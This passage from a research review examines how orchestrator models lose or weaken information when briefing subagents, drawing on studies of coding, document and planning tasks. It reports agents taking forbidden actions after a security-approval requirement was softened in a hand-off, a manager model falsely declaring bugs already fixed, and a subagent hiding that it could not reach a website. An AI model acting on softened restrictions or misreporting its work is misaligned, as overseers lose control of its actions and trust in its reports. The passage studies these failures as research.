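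Another 25 builds failed over the names of output fields, which the orchestrator had to get from the customer. In 19 of them it never got the names, and in the other six the subagent had the names but made a mistake. None failed because the orchestrator had the names and didn't pass them on. Orchestrators may pass on a name they have just asked for more reliably than one in their standing instructions.

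In one lossy build of the contract reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8's brief to its subagent mentioned an optional list of files and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that tried the names `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the program never read the contract. It scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build of the same task, Opus 4.8 told the subagent to decode the "file data", and that program scored 0.50. Like "keep the API stable", the first brief is clear only to a reader who already knows the missing detail.

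Contract review accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. The specification for that task doesn't describe the input format, so the orchestrator could find the name `file_data` only in its system prompt. The specification for analysing customer calls does mention the name, and only one of the 42 builds for that task lost it. The mention may have reminded the orchestrator, or the subagent may have opened the specification itself. If reminders made the difference, many of the losses happened because the orchestrator overlooked the name in its system prompt, rather than because it firmly believed the subagent already knew it.

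### Stronger models lost the name less often

The table shows how often each model lost the name and how accurate its programs were on average across all seven tasks. The accuracy figures come from runs in which the models also tested and revised their programs.

| Model | Average accuracy | Builds that lost the name (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% | 4 |
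| Kimi K3 | 51.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.4% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.9% | 8 |

The three most accurate models lost the name in 7% of their builds and the other four in 35%. A more accurate model didn't always lose it less often. Opus 4.8 lost it four times, while the slightly less accurate Kimi K3 never did. Eighteen builds are too few to show that a model never loses the name, since one that loses it 15% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of keeping it in all eighteen.

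Srivastava and colleagues describe the weaker models' losses as intermittent, which is true across the three tasks together, but on contract review the losses were close to routine. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had no losses, so the other five models must have lost the name in 24 of their 30 builds.

The orchestrator and the coding subagent were almost certainly instances of the same model. The paper doesn't state which model ran the subagent, but it prices both agents' tokens at a single model's rates and attributes one subagent's formatting errors to the model under test.

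The orchestrator and subagent were the same model, so there was no capability gap and the experiment tests only whether the writer passes on facts. This limits what we can learn from it about strong models writing for weaker ones. The results support premises 1 and 2, because orchestrators omitted a fact that they had and the subagent needed. They count against premise 4 for facts of this kind, because the losses shrank as the models got stronger.

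However, whenever the delegating model was stronger, so was the subagent. Srivastava and colleagues counted a loss only if the finished program failed to use `file_data`. If a brief omitted that name but a strong subagent guessed it or found it in a file, no loss would be counted. Opus 5 could therefore have had no losses because it wrote better briefs, read them better, or both. Separating these explanations requires changing one model at a time, as in experiments where strong managers direct weak workers.

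Srivastava and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose the name because they are worse at keeping track of details over a long task. The losses are concentrated in contract review, which fits this explanation. Losing track of a fact is a different problem from leaving it out on the assumption that the subagent already has it. Better long-context performance could fix the first problem without improving the orchestrator's judgment of what the subagent needs to be told.

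The hand-off itself seems to be responsible. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 built the same programs in Claude Code or Codex, where a single agent both read the interface description and wrote the code. In 18 builds each, none of them failed to read an attachment. But those agents got the description in a file, which may be easier to use than a line in a system prompt. Srivastava and colleagues now plan to give their subagent a file too.

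Contract reviewers with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models had most of the losses and would probably have scored lower anyway, so the missing name explains only part of the difference.

Orchestrators may do more damage by failing to ask the customer for requirements than by failing to pass them on to subagents. Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements the simulated customer could have supplied, more than any other model, while people given the same tasks obtained 83%. When Srivastava and colleagues supplied all the specifications at the start, the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose in all four comparisons, by 7 to 20 points. They did not test these gains for statistical significance. Still, many briefs may be incomplete because the orchestrator never learned what was missing, which is a failure of premise 2.

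### Requirements that turn into advice

A requirement can also reach the subagent in a weaker form. For example, the orchestrator might turn "the API must not change" into "try to avoid API changes". Anyone checking the brief will find the requirement mentioned, but the subagent may treat it as a preference.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change in simulated office tasks. In one, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor, but the required security approval is missing. A model acting as reviewer identified the problem. A separate model call then wrote a hand-off that described the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The model choosing the action, in another call, read the hand-off but not the full policy. It acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

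Sun and colleagues measured the completeness and preservation of hand-offs. A hand-off is complete if it contains all four parts of the original restriction: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can provide it and what to do instead. It preserves the restriction if it still makes the action depend on resolving the problem. A hand-off that mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality keeps one of the four parts and does not preserve the restriction.

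They then added parts of the restriction back to weakened hand-offs. The table shows how often the model reading the hand-off chose a forbidden action, with 64 runs per row.

| Added to the hand-off | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| What is missing | 73.4% |
| Who can provide it | 21.9% |
| What to do instead | 10.9% |
| That the action must stop | 0.0% |
| All four | 0.0% |

Stating that approval was missing hardly helped, but stating that the action must stop solved the problem completely. This fits Pu and colleagues' finding that a vague mention can do more harm than no mention. For the date bug, "do not rename the arguments" would probably protect the argument names better than "other programs call this function".

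An agent can act correctly even when the hand-off it receives is poor. In another test, Sun and colleagues left the weakened hand-offs unchanged but told the agent reading them to check for authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The hand-offs still lacked the restriction, so any later agent without that instruction would face the same risk.

The experiment can't show how often orchestrators weaken requirements unprompted, because the researchers deliberately set up conditions that encouraged it. Some hand-offs were compressed over several rounds, which weakened 97.2% of the restrictions. Others left approval to the next agent, which weakened 76.7%. The researchers also told the reader not to treat mere caveats as obstacles, which probably made weakened restrictions more dangerous. Even so, many weakened restrictions did not lead to forbidden actions,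 which followed 31.9% of the hand-offs compressed over several rounds and 60.8% of those that left approval to the next agent.

Model size doesn't explain which models weakened restrictions most often. Across all conditions, including the controls, Qwen3.5-397B weakened 16.2% of restrictions and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B weakened 25.0%, but the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro weakened 70.4% without reasoning and 64.8% with it. In a smaller sample, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% without reasoning and 17.6% with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also stood out among large models in Zhang's role-playing tests, where it kept using speech that its character couldn't have understood.

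### Passing on the whole context

An orchestrator can avoid leaving out facts by giving the subagent everything it has seen. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches and work with files. Subagents received only their instruction, the orchestrator's entire context, or relevant context that the orchestrator had selected and condensed.

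The system answered 42 questions correctly with no context beyond the instruction, 42 with the full context and 46 with selected context, according to the scores for each difficulty level. (The paper's averages of 86% for no context and 96% for selected context don't match these scores.) A difference of four questions could easily be chance. It is more interesting that the full context didn't improve the score. Ruan and colleagues think it buried useful details among irrelevant ones.

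They also kept the subagents' model the same and weakened the orchestrator, which is the first of the two tests that premise 4 needs. With Gemini-3-Flash in both roles, the system answered 80.0% of the GAIA questions. With the far weaker Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator, it answered 57.0%. Training Qwen on 2,000 examples of Gemini's orchestration raised this to 68.5%. The system clearly did better with the stronger orchestrator, but an orchestrator also decides how to divide the task and when to try again. The trained Qwen made 56% more attempts than before training, so the figures don't isolate the quality of the briefs.

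A full context can also contain conclusions that the orchestrator has since abandoned. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how models of different sizes handle such conclusions. In a typical problem, the model sees a list of purchases and has to name the category with the highest total. An outdated note names groceries, which had the highest total before the last restaurant bills arrived, and a current note correctly names dining. The list alone is enough to find the answer, so a model that does worse with the notes than without them must have relied on the outdated one.

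Qwen3-1.7B answered 66% of the problems correctly from the evidence alone. When it also inherited the current note and one copy of the outdated one, it answered about 90% correctly. With 32 copies of the outdated note instead of one, its accuracy fell to 47%. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters still did better with the 32 copies than with the evidence alone. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well in both cases, because the current note helped about as much as the outdated copies hurt.

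Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable range of abilities a danger band. The band is less certain than the general advantage of stronger readers. In a second model family, Llama, the smallest model was also harmed, which suggests that every model below some threshold of ability is vulnerable. On two sets of real questions, outdated notes did no significant net harm to any model at the standard difficulty.

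Few real contexts repeat a mistake 32 times, but a single copy was enough to harm the 1.7-billion-parameter model when the parent model wrote the notes itself. In half of those cases, though, the parent hadn't first made the intended mistake and then corrected it. In a smaller test, outdated notes hurt this model when they came last but not when they came first.

Stronger models did well only because they could compare the two notes. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the current note, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, even though it could have worked out the answer from the list. An orchestrator that first attributes the date bug to the display code and later traces it to the parser should therefore leave the first theory out of the brief or state clearly that it was wrong. If the brief includes only the first theory, even a fairly capable subagent may follow it.

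Accuracy was highest, averaging 94.8% across four models, when the readers received only the evidence and the current note. It was 73.7% when 32 outdated notes were added and 71.5% with the evidence alone. The 94.8% is the most that selecting notes could achieve, because the researchers supplied the correct conclusion themselves, whereas a real orchestrator has to identify which of its conclusions still hold.

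### The same length in a different form

An orchestrator that can't pass on all its context has to choose what form to pass it on in. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms on its benchmark, HSC-Bench, where one model takes over another's unfinished work. Six models received either the most recent part of the transcript or an equally long structured record, measured in tokens, of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-4.1 wrote every structured record, so the benchmark can't show whether a stronger model would have left out more or less.

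On 300 coding tasks, the readers had to find the parts of a repository relevant to a problem. All six did better with the structured record. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.075 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and irrelevant lines. When the earlier work had uncovered relevant files, the structured record kept 93.0% of their paths on average, while the recent transcript kept 12.6%. The orchestrator in the date example could lose the UTC file in the same way if it read that file early and passed on only its latest steps.

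The other 739 tasks tested whether the reader could continue correctly, for example by respecting the user's earlier choices and not repeating a completed update. The table gives the average percentage of requirements met. The last column shows results for readers who received the whole history.

| Reader | Recent transcript | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
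| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 | 89.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 88.9 |

The structured record helped five readers but hurt Kimi K2, whose scores fell on tasks that involved tools. Structure seems to have mattered as well as brevity. GPT-5.4 scored only 87.3 with a prose summary of similar length, although the length limit cut some of those summaries short.

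The advantage also depends on how success is defined. All six readers met every requirement of a task more often with the structured record than with the recent transcript, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When Li and colleagues also checked whether the reader reported an order's status in the right field, five of the six did better with the recent transcript. Most of those reversals could be due to chance, but they suggest that the original gain is not robust.

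Every reader did better with the full history than with either shorter form, which is the best evidence here for passing on everything. The full history helped weaker readers at least as much as strong ones. However, the researchers kept only tasks that a test model could largely solve with the full history, which favoured that condition. These histories may also have contained less irrelevant or outdated material than an hour of real programming would produce.

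An ideal brief could work even better than the full history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the tasks when it had the full history, and in 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly. A large part of the job is working out what is still true from a long record, and an orchestrator that has followed the work from the start is well placed to do that for the subagent.

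The reader may not use even a clear record. On one task, the hand-off listed an address update as complete, but both DeepSeek and Qwen repeated it.

### What developers tell orchestrators to include

Anthropic's standard advice is to include the objective, the expected output, the tools to use and the boundaries of the task in a brief. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, credits this list to Anthropic's account of its own research system, where vague requests had led subagents to duplicate searches and leave gaps. The slides add a budget and a rule for when to stop. They also recommend passing files between agents instead of retelling their contents, because summaries lose source links, qualifications and open questions first.

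For the date bug, an orchestrator using the four fields might tell the subagent to find and fix the fault that shows dates a day late, return a patch and a short report, use search and the test suite, and not rename any arguments. This brief is much better than the original twelve words. Having to write down boundaries could well prompt the orchestrator to state the rule about argument names.

But none of the fields is for what the orchestrator has learned that the subagent hasn't, so UTC could still be left out, as `file_data` was. The advice to pass files would help if the orchestrator realised that the UTC file mattered. The slides recommend matching the model to the difficulty of the job, with cheap models for mechanical work and strong ones for challenging a design. They don't suggest writing fuller briefs for weaker models, which a capability gap requires.

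Anthropic has also begun to advise some customers to delegate less. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons at large companies, a single agent that loads instructions as needed frequently outperformed designs with several subagents, often at a lower cost. The article still recommends subagents for parallel work and for tasks where an overfull context measurably hurts performance. Using a single agent avoids losing context in briefs, but the expensive model then has to do all the work.

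## Strong managers directing weak workers

The orchestrators that lost a field name in Srivastava and colleagues' study were delegating to instances of the same model, so only an information gap could cause trouble. A strong model directing a much weaker one also faces a capability gap. Several experiments have tried this arrangement on real tasks, but most measure how many tasks the team solved, not what the briefs left out, so they are indirect evidence about briefs.

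### A manager that can't see the code

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested whether an expensive model can direct a cheap one on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues (bug reports and requests) from Python projects. A fix counts if the project's tests pass afterwards. The manager was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could only read and write text and had no access to the code. The worker was GPT-5-mini, which could read files, edit them and run commands. They worked in four steps:

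1. The manager reads the issue and sets two or three small investigations, such as finding a method and reporting how it handles a missing value.
2. Workers investigate and report back in prose. The manager can ask for more, up to three rounds in total.
3. The manager writes a plan that gives the cause, the places to edit, the changes to make and what to leave alone.
4. A worker carries out the plan. The manager approves the result or sends corrections, again for up to three rounds.

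| Arrangement | 200 issues | Subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet manages GPT-5-mini | 62% | 64% |
| Sonnet works alone | 60% | 58% |
| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 53% | – |
| GPT-5-mini works alone | 51% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini manages GPT-5-mini | – | 42% |

Sonnet's direction raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 11 points, while review alone added two. The managed team solved four more issues than Sonnet working alone, so the two are effectively tied. Liu estimates that managing took about 6,600 of Sonnet's tokens per issue, compared with 30,000 when Sonnet did the work itself.

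The managed worker also used about four times as many tokens as GPT-5-mini did alone, so the extra attempts might have helped regardless of what the manager wrote. But when GPT-5-mini filled both roles, the team used even more tokens and solved 21 of 50 issues, one fewer than GPT-5-mini alone, which counts against this explanation. The result suggests that the procedure helps little without a capable manager, though a difference of one issue is too small to support Liu's conclusion that a weak manager does harm. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of planners and executors, similarly found that teams scored about 50% when the weak Gemini-2.0-flash carried out a stronger model's plans, and only about 30% when Gemini wrote them.

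According to Liu, the weak manager's plans looked plausible but named files that didn't exist or relied on misreadings of the workers' reports. These plans were wrong rather than underspecified, and the workers carried them out as written.

### How much freedom to give the worker

Liu also compared three ways of presenting the plan on 50 issues. Workers solved 52% when told to follow the plan exactly, 54% when told to use their own judgment in every round, and 64% when given freedom on the first attempt and strict corrections after that.

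Strict instructions failed when the manager had guessed wrongly about the code, because the worker couldn't adapt. In eight of the 50 cases, the worker produced no usable change. Workers with complete freedom sometimes abandoned the plan or tried to improve unrelated code. With the combined method, the first attempt showed the manager what the code was like, so the manager could give precise corrections.

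The size of the advantage is uncertain. Two identical runs of an earlier version solved five and four of the same ten issues, and Liu warns that small samples can vary by ten points. The combined method beat strict instructions by only six issues. The drop in empty results from eight to none is less likely to be due to chance. A worker with some freedom can apparently recover from a mistake in the plan, whereas a fuller brief from the same uninformed manager might not correct it.

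### Between "fix the bug" and line numbers

Liu claims that even strong models, including Sonnet and DeepSeek, had trouble describing a task at a useful level of detail. They tended to give either vague orders such as "fix the bug" or commands to read particular lines of a file. Liu thinks a good brief explains the intent and what the manager has learned, and leaves the execution to the worker. In Liu's view, models lack this skill because they train as single agents that both reason and act, and seldom practise writing tasks for others.

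This is the most direct support in these experiments for the idea that strong models write underspecified briefs, but it is weak. Liu doesn't report how often the drift occurred or how much it hurt. The observation also seems to come from trials of a different set-up, in which the manager directed every step. In the 200-issue experiment, the worker's first repair prompt contained the full text of the issue, so even if the plan had said only "fix the bug", GPT-5-mini would have known about as much as when it worked alone.

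The manager may also have left out information because it didn't have it. One repair needed an extra parameter that wasn't in any worker's report, so the manager's plan omitted it. In one run the worker added the parameter unprompted and solved the issue, but in an identical run it didn't. Premise 2 fails here because the manager never had the missing information.

Liu kept the code from the manager because, in a test on only five issues, early versions that could read it tended to declare that the bug was already fixed. The manager therefore had little knowledge of the code that it could wrongly assume the worker shared. Orchestrators in Claude Code read files, so they can know facts that they fail to pass on.

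The instructions also drifted in both directions, sometimes towards vague orders and sometimes towards line numbers. The manager seems to have had no stable estimate of how much detail the worker needed, whereas a curse of knowledge should have made it consistently say too little.

### Instructions with several steps

A strong model can also ask for too much at once. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4o in the cloud with small models that could run on a laptop. Only the small model saw the document, such as a company's annual report or a set of medical records. When the two models conversed freely, GPT-4o often gave complicated instructions that covered a long text, even though its prompt specified that it was working with a small model.

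To find out how much this mattered, Narayan and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions with one to four parts about short passages from financial documents. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered them.

| Parts in the question | Accuracy | Expected if parts failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 49% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% |

The last column assumes that an answer counted only if every part was right. On that assumption, the small model's success rate on each part fell from 70% to about 60% when a question had several parts. This is the drop in s from the two-probability model, and here it appears with as few as two parts. The small model could fail these questions even if they were fully specified.

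To remedy this, Narayan and colleagues restricted what the strong model could ask. GPT-4o writes a short program that generates many single-step jobs, each about a small piece of the document. The small model completes each job or abstains, and GPT-4o combines the answers. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions. GPT-4o alone averaged 72.4%.

| Small model | Free conversation | Single-step jobs |
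|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 63.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 51.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 23.6% | 67.6% |

The readers that did worst in free conversation gained the most, which fits the idea that GPT-4o's instructions had been too hard for them. However, the new method also gave them shorter texts to read, which may also explain the gains, since longer texts hurt accuracy in a separate test. The new method cost more than free conversation, but less than a quarter of what GPT-4o cost alone.

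All these models date from 2024, and newer small models can probably handle more steps. But Liu noticed a similar weakness in GPT-5-mini. When told to investigate how two features of a program interact, it often described a plan without carrying it out. It was reliable only when given one specific instruction at a time.

### Choosing subtasks that need little explaining

A strong model can avoid much of the difficulty of writing instructions for a weak model by doing the hard-to-explain parts itself. Gu and Lin gave their strong models a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, and to "make the code changes yourself". The small models searched for relevant code, read files, ran tests and wrote throwaway scripts to reproduce bugs.

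This worked even with very weak readers. On DeepSWE, GPT-6.1-Sol solved as many tasks with the 27-billion-parameter model as it did alone, and one more with the 2-billion-parameter model. Delegating to either one cut Sol's cost by about two thirds. With the 27-billion-parameter model, Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, as many as it did alone, at 59% lower cost. Delegation saved less on short coding tasks and sometimes cost more than working alone. It also took longer. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 for Sol alone.

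Gu and Lin also ran the same teams without the instruction. The table shows how many of the 50 DeepSWE tasks they solved.

| Model running the subagents | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 | 34 |
| 27 billion parameters | 28 | 29 |
| 2 billion parameters | 22 | 30 |

The weakest reader, the 2-billion-parameter model, gained the most, at eight tasks, as one would expect if Sol had been giving it work that it couldn't do. But the instruction also tells Sol to ask for short reports, stop keeping a task list and check any fact that a fix depends on, and any of these could have helped. Sol's own instances gained five tasks, so part of the weakest reader's gain may have little to do with its weakness, or may be chance.

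Briefs are easier to write when the orchestrator makes the edits itself, because most of the unstated requirements concern the edits. For the date bug, it could ask a small model to list every call that passes `tz` by name, and later to run the tests. The search might have only two requirements, both easy to state. The weak reader in the invented example would meet both about 90% of the time, compared with 18% for meeting all ten requirements when the brief states six. The orchestrator never has to state the rule against renaming arguments, because it knows the rule and makes the change itself.

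Sol's 45-word briefs were evidently good enough for finding code and running tests, but they don't show that Sol could explain a whole repair to a 2-billion-parameter model at that length or any other.

Delegating the investigation creates a new risk, since the subagent has to write a report for a reader that hasn't seen what it saw. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent couldn't open a website that barred automated visitors. It didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending it back. A small model that reads the file about UTC could likewise leave the convention out of its report.

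In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found the same division of labour useful in larger teams. Their agents could run a program but not read its code, and had to rebuild it. GPT-5.6 Sol led the team, and each worker saw only the subtask Sol wrote for it. When cheap workers explored the program before Sol wrote the code, the team got 47.5% of the improvement it got with workers running on Sol, for 13.9% of the added cost. The team did worse than Sol alone when the cheap workers wrote the code.

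Workers were most useful for writing code on a second benchmark, where the agents received an outline of each library and its tests. Samway and colleagues suggest that the outline had already done most of the planning. It also gave workers a detailed specification that didn't depend on the lead's brief. The benchmark has only 16 tasks, but the result suggests that a weak model can take on harder work when the requirements don't come only from the manager's instructions.

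### What success rates reveal about the briefs

With Sonnet directing it, GPT-5-mini matched Sonnet's success rate, so anything missing from Sonnet's plans did little net damage, at least when the worker also had the issue text and up to three attempts. But success rates also depend on how the manager divides and reviews the work, so using them to compare instructions requires keeping both the same.

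Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, came close to this by changing only the planner. A 30-billion-parameter coding model attempted each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once. Unlike Liu's manager, the planners could explore the code before planning.

| Source of the plan | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The 30-billion-parameter model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 49.2% |
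| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Plans from both Claude models helped the weak model much more than its own plans did, but Sonnet's plans worked better than those of Opus, the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may require reasoning that the weak model can't manage, while Sonnet's may spell out more steps. This explanation would fit premise 4, but they didn't check the plans for missing steps. They also suggest that Sonnet's style may suit Claude Code better. The difference between Sonnet's and Opus's plans is only 9 to 18 issues, so it may be due to chance.

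*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer sign of the same pattern. It tested small and large Qwen models as both planner and executor. On questions about financial documents, replacing a 4-billion-parameter planner with a 27-billion-parameter one lowered the small executor's accuracy from 28.7% to 20.0%, but the large executor's only from 60.0% to 57.3%. The larger planner's plans therefore seem to have suited the small executor less well than the large one.

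In other fields, however, the stronger planner helped. It raised success by 29 points on clinical tasks and 20 points on SWE-bench Lite, averaged over the two executors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the type of task determines whether the planner or the executor limits a team. On the financial questions, the executor still had to find and read the right passages, even with a good plan.

A stronger manager does not always get more from the same worker, either. In *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models each directed the same worker through long coding tasks, using only written instructions. The worker finished 27.5% of the tasks without a manager and 31.3% when a script repeated the goal after each round. It finished 33.8% with Claude Opus 4.8 as manager, and the same share with the far smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Two of the other managers did worse than the script. The managers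 saw only reports of the work and also decided when to stop, so a poor result could reflect stopping at the wrong time as much as bad instructions.

A low success rate is even harder to interpret, because the failures may not come from the brief. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 handed entire coding tasks to two small models with about 30 billion parameters each. Working alone, Opus passed all 45 runs. With one small model, 12 of 45 runs passed, and with the other, none did.

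Opus read and rejected the small model's code in only 13 of the 78 failures. An automatic check had already rejected 39 for changing a function's parameters and 17 for invalid formatting, and most of the rest ran out of time. In 36 of the 39 parameter cases, the small model had only dropped an underscore from the start of a name. When Jain tested those 36 programs without the check, 19 worked.

In an earlier round of the same project, Opus could list constraints in a separate field of its request, but the software never forwarded that field to the small model. Anyone judging Opus's briefs by the results would have blamed it for omitting constraints it had written down.

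## Prompts that strong models write for weaker ones

Experiments on reusable prompts isolate the effect of a model's writing better than experiments with managed teams. One model writes a prompt, and another uses it on hundreds of questions without further help. If prompts from two different writers lead the same model to different scores, the difference comes from the text.

A reusable prompt is more like the standing instructions in a subagent's system prompt than like a brief for a single task. The weaker model normally gets each question in full, so the prompt rarely has to pass on facts like the program's use of UTC. It has to tell the model to do things it wouldn't do unprompted. These experiments therefore mainly test how stronger models handle the capability gap between themselves and weaker ones.

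### Do large models' prompts overwhelm small readers?

Many tools for improving prompts have a large model rewrite them. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the resulting prompts overwhelm small models because they are wordy and full of instructions. If this is right, a strong model writing for a weak one should usually write shorter prompts with fewer instructions.

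Their direct evidence is a few examples. In one, two models with 7 billion parameters had to write a haiku about the ocean from a prompt based on GPT-4's rewriting. Both also explained the poem, which the task didn't call for. The examples can't show how often this happens, and the small models might have added the same explanations with a shorter prompt.

Zhu and colleagues' scores give a better test. One of the tools they compared, FIPO, is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rewrite prompts. If such prompts overwhelm small readers, those readers should score lower with FIPO's versions than with the originals. The table gives each reader's average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of questions. MePO is Zhu and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter rewriting model.

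| Reader | Original prompt | Reader's own rewrite | FIPO | MePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 29.4 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 58.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 32.2 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 41.1 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 69.7 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 48.8 | 51.5 | 53.2 | 57.1 |

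FIPO's prompts beat the originals for all six models that received them. They also beat the models' own rewrites for every model except the smallest, where the scores differed by less than a point. These results suggest that the prompts didn't overwhelm the small models.

MePO did best throughout. Zhu and colleagues trained it to write prompts that are clear and precise, keep all the original information and give only brief guidance on reasoning. But MePO also started from a newer model than FIPO and used different training data, so its lead doesn't show that brevity helped.

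One of MePO's successful rewrites is longer than the original prompt. The question is how long a download takes if it fails partway through, waits for an update and starts again. MePO's version adds that the total must include the first attempt, the interruption and the restart. This helps the small model by stating a step that a stronger model would take without being told.

Another example shows a risk of making prompts clearer. The original question mentions 2% interest on phones bought over three months, without specifying whether the rate is monthly or total. MePO's version specifies that it is total, which is a guess. An orchestrator that resolves an ambiguity by guessing could produce a brief that is complete but wrong.

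The models that received the prompts in this study date from 2023 and 2024. Zhu and colleagues ran compressed versions of them and limited their answers to about 500 tokens, so a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning could have scored lower because the answer was cut off. Current small models can handle much longer instructions, so even the weak evidence of overload may not apply to them.

Added guidance can also hurt stronger models' performance. With MePO's prompts, Llama 3.3 70B improved on three question sets but dropped by 2.7 and 1.2 points on the two where it had scored highest.

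### Moving a prompt to another reader

A prompt that works well for one model can harm another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used six automatic methods to tune prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. In four of the methods, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed changes to the instructions. It solved 55.4% of the test puzzles itself, far more than any of the eight models.

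They then took the best prompt tuned on each of seven models and gave it, unchanged, to the others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved on the receiving model's original score, 16 did worse and two stayed the same. The tuning had not used the receiving models' mistakes, so this tests prompts written without seeing how the recipient fails.

The prompt that transferred best to other models came from tuning on Jev 1.13, a weak model that chooses from a list of legal moves and solved only 7.3% of the puzzles at first. This prompt helped all seven other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than the 16.3% it averaged with the best method tuned on DeepSeek itself. This shows that instructions tuned on a weak model's results can contain advice that also helps stronger ones. It doesn't show that weak models write good instructions for strong ones, because Jev didn't write the prompt.

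Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning. Its score rose from 26.3% to 33.9% with the best method, but the prompt selected for it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A prompt can evidently fit one model so closely that it works poorly for others. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) likewise reports from a banking benchmark that different models can be prone to different failures under the same prompt.

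Length doesn't explain which prompts worked. Flash Lite's best prompts averaged 930 characters and consisted mostly of solved puzzles. Several other models' best prompts had 2,100 to 3,600 characters and contained more advice, but brought smaller gains. Adding solved puzzles lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%, and no method improved its average.

Even the best prompts transferred little of Gemini's ability. DeepSeek's rise to 17.6% closed about 8% of the gap between it and Gemini, by the adapted version of Burns and colleagues' measure. One reason may be that DeepSeek and four of the other readers answered in about a dozen tokens, which left them no room to work through advice such as checking every forcing move.

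### Writing after seeing the reader fail

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained a model to write prompts based on another model's mistakes. The writer was Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and the reader was GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason only briefly. Each round of training had these steps:

1. The reader attempts ten questions with a plain prompt.
2. The writer sees all ten attempts, including the reader's reasoning, its answers, which ones were right and what the correct answers were.
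3. The writer composes one prompt for the whole benchmark, without tailoring it to a single question. It does this eight times for each set of attempts.
4. The reader tries the same ten questions again with each new prompt.
5. The writer's reward for each prompt is the reader's accuracy, and training makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like the better ones.

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH (varied reasoning problems), and PlanBench (stacking blocks in as few moves as possible). Each writer wrote 12,800 prompts during training. They then compared the trained writers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which received the same instructions and the same kinds of attempts. Each writer produced ten prompts from ten sets of attempts. The table gives the reader's average accuracy on several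 hundred new questions.

| Writer of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |
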